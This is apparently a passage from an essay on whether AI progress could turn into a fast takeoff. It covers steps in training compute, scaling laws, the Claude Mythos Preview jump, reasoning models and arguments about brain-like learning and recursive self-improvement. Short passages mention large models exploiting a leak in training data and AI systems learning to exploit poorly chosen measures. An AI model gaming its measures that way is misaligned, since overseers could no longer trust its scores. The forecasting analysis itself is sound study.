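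New generations of chips also make training compute rise unevenly. A laboratory that expects much better chips next year has a reason to delay its largest run. The model must also be affordable to use after training, and a very large one may have to wait for hardware with enough memory to run it efficiently. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood lists GPT-4.5's price at 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output, and suggests that the model's size explains the difference.

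A company can sometimes take the next step in training compute earlier by training across several sites instead of waiting for one huge one. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that the compute for GPT-4.5 was "not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had to connect several clusters and change the software it had used for GPT-4. In the same discussion, fault tolerance came up as a requirement for the next tenfold increase, because some chip is nearly always failing in a large enough system and the run has to continue anyway. But training across sites adds engineering work, which is easier to do once for a large increase than repeatedly for small ones.

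A failed run at this scale is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around 500 million dollars. Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under that name, describes how a run can go wrong even after every small test succeeded, because some bugs barely affect a small model but ruin a large one. For example, a programming error might leak a little information about the word the model is supposed to predict. A small model can't use the leak, so its results look normal, but a large model learns to exploit it and becomes very good at predicting the training text while learning much less about language.

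A training run also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model's weights. Researchers can try dozens of settings on a small model, but trying dozens at full size would multiply the cost of the run. Signals inside the network may also grow with its size until training becomes unstable. Beren credits part of scaling's success to methods that control these signals and let researchers transfer settings from small models to large ones. Laboratories therefore have good reason to spend months preparing and then commit to one large run.

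### From a series of small models to one large run

The preparation relies on scaling laws. Researchers train several small models with different amounts of compute C, measure the error L of each, and fit a curve such as

L = c + aC<sup>−b</sup>

where c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. They then read off the error to expect from a much larger run.

Suppose that models trained with 10<sup>19</sup>, 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP have errors of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase reduced the error by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, or four fifths as much. If every further tenfold increase brings four fifths of the gain before it, the error will fall towards 1.70. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, four tenfold increases later, should have an error of about 1.96. The three small runs together use about a hundredth of one per cent of the large run's compute.

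Small inaccuracies grow when extrapolated this far. If the third model's error had been 2.35, the second gain would have been three quarters of the first, and the forecast would have been 2.04. Researchers therefore train more than three small models and check that their errors all lie on one curve.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes the best-known case. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on internal company code excluded from the training data, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a programming test, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

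A laboratory that can forecast a training run from models ten thousand times smaller can more easily raise compute in steps, because it does not need to train a model of every size in between. It can go straight from small tests to the largest run its chips allow.

Beren points out that reinforcement learning has no publicly accepted scaling law comparable to those for pre-training, although it clearly improves with more compute. A company that wants to spend heavily on post-training therefore has to rely more on experiments, which cost less on a smaller model. This fits Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5.

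### How a step distorts the trend

Suppose a laboratory's training compute grows fivefold a year on average, but in a single 25-fold step every two years. Just before a step, the laboratory uses the same training compute as two years earlier, while steady growth would have raised it almost 25-fold. A day later, it is exactly on the trend. The public sees two years without growth and then a leap, although the average growth rate has not changed.

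Algorithms keep improving between steps. If they improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year between steps, which is about 40 per cent of the average rate of 1.18 with steps included. The step then adds 1.4 orders of magnitude at once, equal to about 14 months of average growth. Someone who compared the new model with one released two months earlier would find growth seven and a half times as fast as the average.

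A step of this size would cover about a third of Davidson's four-order-of-magnitude gap. If it came late in a takeoff, people might have no experience with the models in between.

A laboratory can also raise training compute in a step without buying chips, by giving its largest run a bigger share of the compute it already has. GPT-4.5 probably cost somewhat less than 500 million dollars to train, and OpenAI spent about ten times that on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of the company's compute that year went to experiments. A laboratory that normally uses 5 per cent of its compute for its largest run could use 50 per cent instead, a tenfold increase equal to about 1.4 years of a fivefold annual trend (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43).

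A laboratory that raises one training run's share of its compute from the usual 5 per cent to about half cannot do so again, because another tenfold increase would take five times as much compute as it has. While the run lasts, experiments and customers are left with about half of the laboratory's compute. If the next run gets only the usual 5 per cent, it will be smaller than the last one until the laboratory's total compute has grown tenfold, which takes 20 months at fourfold a year. Moving compute into one run therefore produces a model earlier than the trend would have, but the laboratory may then train nothing larger for a while.

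### What more compute does to ability

GPT-4.5 is the clearest test of a step up in pre-training compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how well it should perform from the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so most of the difference between the models should come from compute. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the Llama trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

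Many people were still disappointed with GPT-4.5. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. This disappointment can be consistent with the trend. The step up in compute delivered roughly the gain that earlier models implied, but reasoning methods could deliver the same gain for far less money, and customers cared more about coding than average performance.

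Beren's account of how models learn suggests why coding in particular might lag. A model first learns patterns that occur throughout its training text, and only later the rarer and more complicated ones. The web contains little advanced mathematics or good research code, so a model trained on ordinary web text gets much better at predicting gossip and forum posts before it improves much at mathematics or code. A much smaller model can learn these skills from more suitable text. The effect of a step up in compute therefore also depends on the training data.

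Researchers disagree about whether more compute can also produce abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collects many apparent cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then did clearly better than chance.

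Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Many of the tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability

p<sup>n</sup>

A model that is 80 per cent reliable at each step of a ten-step task completes the whole task 11 per cent of the time. The completion rate rises to 35 per cent at 90 per cent reliability and to 60 per cent at 95 per cent, so gradual improvement at each step produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for partly correct arithmetic, much of the apparent jump became steady improvement.

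The objection shows that a sudden rise in scores need not come from a sudden change inside the model. The practical change is still just as sudden, because a program that is nearly right may be useless. A large step in compute makes it more so. Suppose the three levels of reliability came from a small model, one with five times the compute and one with 25 times. A laboratory that raised compute smoothly would have released the model that succeeds 35 per cent of the time in between. A laboratory that took one 25-fold step would go from 11 to 60 per cent in a single release.

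Google DeepMind's safety strategy rests partly on the assumption that general AI capability will not make large, discontinuous jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort increase relatively gradually. Rohin Shah and colleagues call this "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). If it holds, developers could test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next.

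Error can be predicted, as it was for GPT-4, which supports the view that ability rises gradually when inputs do. Emergent abilities are only weak evidence against this view, because general ability is spread over many tasks. Even if each task had a sharp threshold, the thresholds would lie at different amounts of compute, so average performance would rise fairly smoothly. But a 25-fold step in compute is not gradual, so ability could still leap from one released model to the next, even if this view is correct.

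Inside the laboratory, the increase is more gradual because a run accumulates its compute over months. The company can save and test unfinished versions of the model along the way. These give some warning, though they are not equivalent to finished smaller models, which have been through the final stages of training. Outsiders get this warning only if the company shares it.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

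Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model also scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models.

Anthropic measures that trend with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which draws on internal benchmarks. In the system card it published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best scores, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the breakpoint. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes as 15.5 and 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and 15.7 and 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure is based almost entirely on the difference between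 two models' scores.

The size of Mythos Preview's jump in AECI score is uncertain. Using scores read off Anthropic's chart, the essay puts the rise from Opus 4.6 at about 8 points, or six months of normal progress in two months. The steeper fitted slope would make it 8.6 months. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the score. Outsiders who converted the AECI to Epoch AI's public scale to include other companies' models found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend.

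Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations:

- The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating.
- AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, in which case fast progress on such tasks should continue.
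- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

Todd finds the first two most plausible. His evidence for a compute step is that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. According to the essay on the jump, leaked information also placed it in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models.

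A step of that size would be enough. A model five times as large, trained on the same amount of text, needs five times the compute, an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Two months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year adds another 0.08. If effective compute normally grows fifteenfold a year, the total equals about eight months of progress, close to the estimates of six and 8.6. This is only a consistency check, since prices are a crude guide to size and Anthropic may also have changed the amount of text.

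The best available guess at the run's compute gives less support to Todd's explanation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated from Anthropic's total chip supply that the run used around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. As the essay points out, that is roughly on the long-term trend for the largest runs. The run could still have been a large step for Anthropic if its earlier models were below the trend, but nobody has published reliable figures for them.

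Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details were confidential. A research advance can coincide with a larger training run, so the interviews count against Todd's fourth explanation more than against his second.

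The estimated productivity gains are also too small for the fourth explanation. Staff who answered an informal survey estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that even this would less than double the overall rate of progress, partly because promising ideas still need compute for large tests. Any speed-up in developing Mythos Preview itself would have had to come from earlier models. In February, Anthropic's researchers had put the benefit of Opus 4.6 at a factor of two at the median, far too little for the threefold speed-up that Todd's explanation requires.

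Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic fitted a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above, within the error bars. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities either.

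The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that Mythos Preview had exceeded the trend because of its size. The pattern fits that explanation, since models of the usual size are on the old trend line and a larger model is above it. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview could speed up research. Because Opus 4.7 is smaller, it also can't show how quickly later models of the larger size would improve.

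### Telling a step from an acceleration

A step raises the level of ability once, while an acceleration raises the rate at which it grows. Just after a jump the two look alike. Suppose that scores normally rise by g points a year and that a step adds s points. Over a period of w years that includes the step, the average rate is

g + s/w

A step of 5.8 points on top of Anthropic's slope of 13.6 points a year makes progress look 3.6 times as fast as normal over two months, but only 1.4 times as fast over one year and 1.2 times over two years. The ratio would not shrink in this way if progress had truly accelerated.

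Forecasts diverge quickly depending on whether a jump is treated as a single step or as the start of a faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts Mythos Preview's score into a time horizon of 87 hours and examines what would happen if the horizon then doubled every month. After seven months, it would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If the jump was a single step and the horizon went back to doubling every three months, it would reach about 440 hours in the same time. The essay presents the faster path as a hypothetical and describes the jump as a likely outlier.

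Steps in training compute can produce a lasting acceleration only if they keep getting larger or closer together, which means average compute growth has increased. The supply of chips, power and money limits how long this can last. Laboratories can also move existing compute into training, but that ends sooner, once they have little left to move.

A shift spread over several models can nevertheless look like acceleration for some time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and each further increase would then add substantially to the total compute budget. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this kind of training let companies gain about two years of ordinary progress during 2024 and 2025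 without raising compute costs faster than before. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

The scores from that period show both a jump and a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several possible trends on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best overall fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between the lines. The reasoning models' line rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. A single step could explain the jump but not the steeper slope, which requires either a shift that is still under way or a lasting change in how fast the methods improve.

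By November 2026 a single step at Mythos Preview no longer fitted Anthropic's record well. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could still make a case for it, but not once the scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased models are included. METR, which had access to those models' scores, was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

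## Does a fast takeoff need a new kind of AI?

More compute can produce a takeoff only if AI methods can turn it into the abilities a takeoff requires. Some people who doubt that language models can do this still expect a fast takeoff. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, does not think language models will lead to superhuman AI, yet he expects a sharper takeoff than almost anyone else does.

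### A learning method like the brain's

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building a brain fit into the small human genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this brain design.

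Byrnes thinks language models use a different and weaker method. He says they lack, for example, the ability to write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human intervention. No AI came close in 2025, and he expects that no language model ever will.

He thinks the difference is that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to roughly what humans already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

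A system that cannot rely on imitation has to learn from scratch, so it may look unimpressive for years. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to surpass everyone. He expects a brain-like AI to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models keep improving, estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes's takeoff would last two years at most, and might last less than a week if a single training run covered the whole step.

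He also expects the new method to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Ten H100 chips, each performing about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would finish a training run in 23 days if they ran at full speed. That roughly matches his guess of a couple of weeks, and thousands of organisations could afford it.

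Byrnes explains how his view differs from other forecasts of a fast takeoff with a qualitative formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimisation power will rise faster because AI systems will do the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will fall sharply once someone finds the right method, so the takeoff he expects would be fast even if AI never helped to improve itself.

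Current trends in compute and algorithms can hardly be used to predict when such a takeoff would begin. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new method was 5 to 25 years away. In December 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress in language models, he still held in *My AGI safety research* that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

### Doubts about language models

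Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. Ephektikoi (2026) writes in *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End to be a Dead End*, an opinion piece written with AI assistance, that LeCun considers models built on word prediction alone a dead end and wants systems that learn how the world works. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still called language models "not a viable path".

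LeCun shares Byrnes's doubt about language models but does not predict a sharp takeoff. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that human-level AI would come gradually, not as a single event. His objection to training models only to predict words applies less directly to the leading models of 2026, which have also had extensive reinforcement learning.

A takeoff requires AI systems that, together with whatever checks their work, make research progress faster than people do. These systems don't have to be free of errors. Ephektikoi argues that language models will always make some errors because they work with probabilities, and that falling error rates prove little because they could level off above the rate of a good professional. Even if they do, checking is often easy in AI research, because researchers can run a program or train a small model and measure the result.

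In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) based his doubts on more than a hundred hours spent working on tools for his own production work. He asked models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Although these tasks were short and self-contained, the models could not do them as a human employee would.

Patel blamed the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. An employee remembers corrections and gradually learns what the employer wants, but a language model normally starts each session with the same weights. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. In 2025, Patel thought that an AI able to learn on the job might become superhuman quite quickly, because its copies could pool what each had learned.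 He also expected companies to release a poor version of continual learning before a good one.

By late 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and considered it plausible in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year he would have put it most of a decade away. He also thought that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

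In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI still lacks general abilities. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot be his video editor. His new claim is that AI can do AI research without these abilities. Such research could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems would have the general abilities that GPT-6 lacks.

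AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known open questions in the field. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models, whereas mathematicians want new concepts and understanding. He argues that a system that solves well-defined problems with great persistence could find many such methods.

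Cindy Wu, one of his critics, answers that defining what to measure is most of the work. A poorly chosen measure rewards systems that learn to exploit it. Patel suggests several measures that would be hard to exploit, such as a model's error on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that good learning methods tend to spread beyond the task they were invented for. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works for text and images of every kind.

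These measures differ in how well they address Wu's argument. Error on unseen text is easy to measure, but it could keep falling for years in models that still learn nothing on the job. How quickly a model masters a new game is closer to a measure of learning on the job. But a company could raise this score by training on thousands of games without improving how well the model learns a new job, and someone would have to notice that this had happened.

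### The argument that a weaker version comes first

In his 2018 essay, Christiano gives a general argument against sudden leaps. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a worse version of most things is easier to make. The worse version may be slow, expensive or unreliable, but if many people are trying to build the technology, it will come first and already do part of the work before the better one arrives. The argument does not depend on language models and applies equally to a brain-like method.

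Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since people built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees, with similar brains, did not. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so it skipped useful intermediate stages that engineers, who select for useful abilities, would develop.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he lists exceptions. The parts for wheeled suitcases were available long before anyone combined them, and Bitcoin could have come years earlier. A simple idea can also be hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof may turn out to be simple.

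Byrnes then asks what would keep a brain-like AI at a middling level. A gradual takeoff requires an obstacle that prevents superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, but doesn't stop the new method from producing impressive results. Christiano can argue that developers would already have used any easy improvement, such as more compute or more copies, to compensate for the weaknesses of earlier systems. Byrnes says this can't be true of every ingredient, because something has to limit the speed of progress, and he sees no candidate for that limit.

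In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter suggests that an early version of the method might match top experts only with a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, and that researchers would need time to close that gap. Closing it would take more than six years at the usual estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, although a new method might improve much faster. In the meantime, a company with a large cluster could use the inefficient version. The commenter expects someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

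Developers could also combine the early version with language models or train it on human text. The brain learns little by pure imitation, but an AI that used the brain's method could learn that way too. It would then be useful earlier in its development, so the new method would cause a smaller break from the existing trend.

The reply also disputes the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. Programs took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero by roughly two to four standard deviations of human players' skill. At that rate, going from a skilled player to one far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, or two to three and a half years if compute for training runs grows fivefold a year. For AI in general, the reply expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans.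 Covering the same range would then take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

These estimates do not refute Byrnes. If the new method needed so little compute, existing data centres could immediately supply a 300-fold increase. The disagreement is therefore about how efficient the first useful version would be, which nobody can measure before it exists.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the same issue in 2021. Yudkowsky thought that a large gain could remain undiscovered even in a profitable field. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late. Christiano thought that heavy investment would find such gains early and spread them out over time. But he granted that one view implies a fast takeoff without predicting anything unusual about existing systems. If brain-like AI is less than ten years away, weaker AI may not have enough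 time to transform the economy first.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because both expected much the same events until shortly before the end. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Christiano gave a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. An AI did reach it, which favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. This is modest evidence about how soon and how fast AI improves, but it is hardly evidence for an undiscovered method, since the winning systems were language models with additional training.

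If Christiano is right, a takeoff would be less sudden but could still be fast. In 2026 he predicted that very rapid progress would come very soon, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### Can known methods automate research?

The argument that present methods could produce a fast takeoff usually starts from the number of researchers that AI could add. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected companies to have enough chips to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent AI researchers by the time AI could do the job. Leading laboratories had a few hundred researchers and engineers, so this would be an increase of more than 100,000-fold. He argued that the AI researchers would need no exotic insight and would only have to do faster what human researchers were already doing.

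Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said he had reluctantly come to a similar view. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that AI would come to do AI research end to end, and that the future after that would be nearly impossible to forecast.

These arguments assume that AI can take over the whole job. If people still have to do one essential part, such as judging which results to trust, more copies of the AI will not replace them. Patel raised this issue in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) by asking three researchers at smaller AI companies what technical obstacle would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036.

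John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, thought that research might stay limited by whatever the models did worst. A model may write far more code than a person without making the person a hundred times as productive, because its judgment is worse and it cannot check itself well enough. He has several times seen users take a new model for human-level AI, then begin to find it stupid after about a month.

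Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, thought it unlikely that AI would master every test and training environment without carrying its skill over to real work, because reinforcement learning already produces some general ability. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten argued that whether a fast takeoff needs a new kind of AI depends on how far transformers trained by reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. In his view, even a million copies of an AI that was 0.1 per cent better than every human researcher might not start a fast takeoff if present methods were a poor starting point.

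In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training systems. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but does not think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers who expect AI to surpass them are generalising from its success at engineering.

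Lambert could be right about engineering and still underestimate the effect, because researchers who can run many more experiments may find better methods by trial and error. Patel's argument from mathematics depends on trial and error working this way. The evidence on both sides is indirect, because no laboratory has yet tested whether progress continues without people in the research process.

### The speed-up of 2024

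Reasoning models allow a limited test of these views. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and other companies soon released their own. If a change in method can speed up progress without a new kind of AI, scores should have begun to rise faster around that time.

They did on three of the four measures that Epoch AI compared, with data up to early 2026: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, and an index of several mathematics benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML V2, which tests whether a model can write working machine-learning programs for unusual tasks.

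The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line,

y = a + bt

and the fastest was a hyperbola,

y = a + b/(t<sub>0</sub> − t)

which rises to infinity at a finite date t<sub>0</sub>. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. They therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its errors over the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the procedure.

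On the three measures that accelerated, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the most accurate forecasts overall. The reasoning line was higher and two to three times as steep. But several steadily accelerating curves forecast individual measures about as well. The data therefore show that progress on these measures sped up, but they don't show whether this was a single change of pace or part of a continuing acceleration, which would have very different implications for a takeoff.

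A single straight line gave the best forecast of the WeirdML index. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The analysis might have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the result is what one would expect if the new training mainly improved the skills that companies trained. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

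The ECI began rising faster in 2024 but has not kept accelerating. Another Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Data up to September 2026 give about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate appears to have held steady. The best-fitting date for the speed-up is five months before o1, so reasoning models may not explain all of the change. Companies used more compute per answer and more reinforcement learning at around the same time, and these causes are hard to separate in the data.

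METR's time horizons rose faster too. METR's original 2025 report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six models. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The time horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and 3.6-fold at the slower one.

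METR has since reported problems with these estimates. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption in its statistical model, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of one doubling. Spread over two years, that would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to only about 93, so the speed-up remains after the correction. A more serious problem is that METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. The series is good evidence of a speed-up in 2024 and 2025, but provides little evidence of what happened afterwards. The tasks are also mostly in software, so they are biased, like the other measures, towards work that a computer can check.

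### Were reasoning models a new technology?

Reasoning models were not a new kind of AI by Byrnes's standard. They use the same transformers as earlier models and are first trained on the same kind of text. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and OpenAI had already used it to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. In 2016 LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the bulk, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to language models and adds that reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of compute than a cherry suggests.

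The scaling laws used for forecasting in early 2024 did not predict that a small amount of reinforcement learning would teach models to reason at length, or that progress on several measures would then roughly double in speed. Reasoning models were a large enough change in method to change the trend, even though each component was familiar.

Researchers disagree about how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* argues that most of it still comes from imitation. One reader who found the essay persuasive suggested that pre-training supplies the reasoning strategies and reinforcement learning improves the model's sense of when to use them. If so, the limit that Byrnes attributes to imitation still applies. But Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that long reinforcement learning sometimes gave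 models abilities that they had lacked entirely. As companies spend more on reinforcement learning, its share of the models' ability should grow.

A difference in information supports Byrnes. During pre-training, a model receives a correction for every word or part of a word that it predicts. In reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, that verdict carries on average

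H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when the chance of success is one half. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the figure is only 0.08 bits. A model that writes 10,000 words per attempt therefore receives at most one bit for all of them.

Fewer bits do not mean proportionally less improvement. A model may learn something from a verdict on a finished program that it would not learn from millions of ordinary web pages. But the method becomes less efficient on long tasks, because each attempt takes more compute and still ends in a single verdict.

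In a 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord drew on this kind of reasoning and OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to produce the gain that a model gets from thinking 100 times as long. He also estimated that companies had already multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning about a million times while at most doubling the total cost of training. He concluded that once this stage costs as much as pre-training, another million-fold increase in its compute would multiply the total cost by about a million too.

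Ord also attributed much of the recent progress to models using more compute for each answer. A company pays for pre-training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time somebody uses the model. If a model needs long thinking to do AI research competently, running millions of copies would cost far more than one would expect from the model's size. Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

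Ord's argument gives a strong reason to doubt that the same gain can be repeated, because companies can go from almost no reinforcement learning to a large amount only once. It does not show that the faster trend must end once they have done so, because cheaper chips, better training tasks and more efficient algorithms all lower the cost of a given result. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026, almost two years after o1, but the date Ord gave for a slowdown had not arrived either.

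It also does not rule out another change of a similar kind. Researchers have made several since the transformer appeared in 2017, including large-scale pre-training, reasoning and learning from human ratings. A trend measured since then already includes the gains from new ideas, so extending it assumes that such ideas will keep coming. Continual learning might be the next one. If a modified language model could learn on the job, the obstacle Patel raised in 2025 would disappear without a wholly new kind of AI. Byrnes would expect such modifications to fall short, and reasoning models can't be used to refute him because they lacked the ability in dispute.

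### If AI finds the new method

Present methods might fall short of superhuman AI but still produce AI researchers that discover a better method. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a common fast-takeoff scenario in which this happens. AI first automates AI research, where computers can check much of the work. Within months, it develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do and can therefore pick up new fields from little data. According to the article, such efficiency will probably require new paradigms. On this account, optimists and doubters agree that a new method is necessary but disagree about whether language models can find it.

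Byrnes thinks language models cannot discover the new method themselves. He expects them to help only as search engines and programming tools do. He is not sure this matters, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery. He thinks the new method would produce a sharp takeoff whoever found it.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a middle position. It expects diminishing returns from AI research within the current paradigm, but grants that sufficiently capable AI systems might find new designs that avoid them. The essay expects people and AI to make such discoveries together in the coming decade. This would make it hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a new kind of AI had caused the takeoff or resulted from it.

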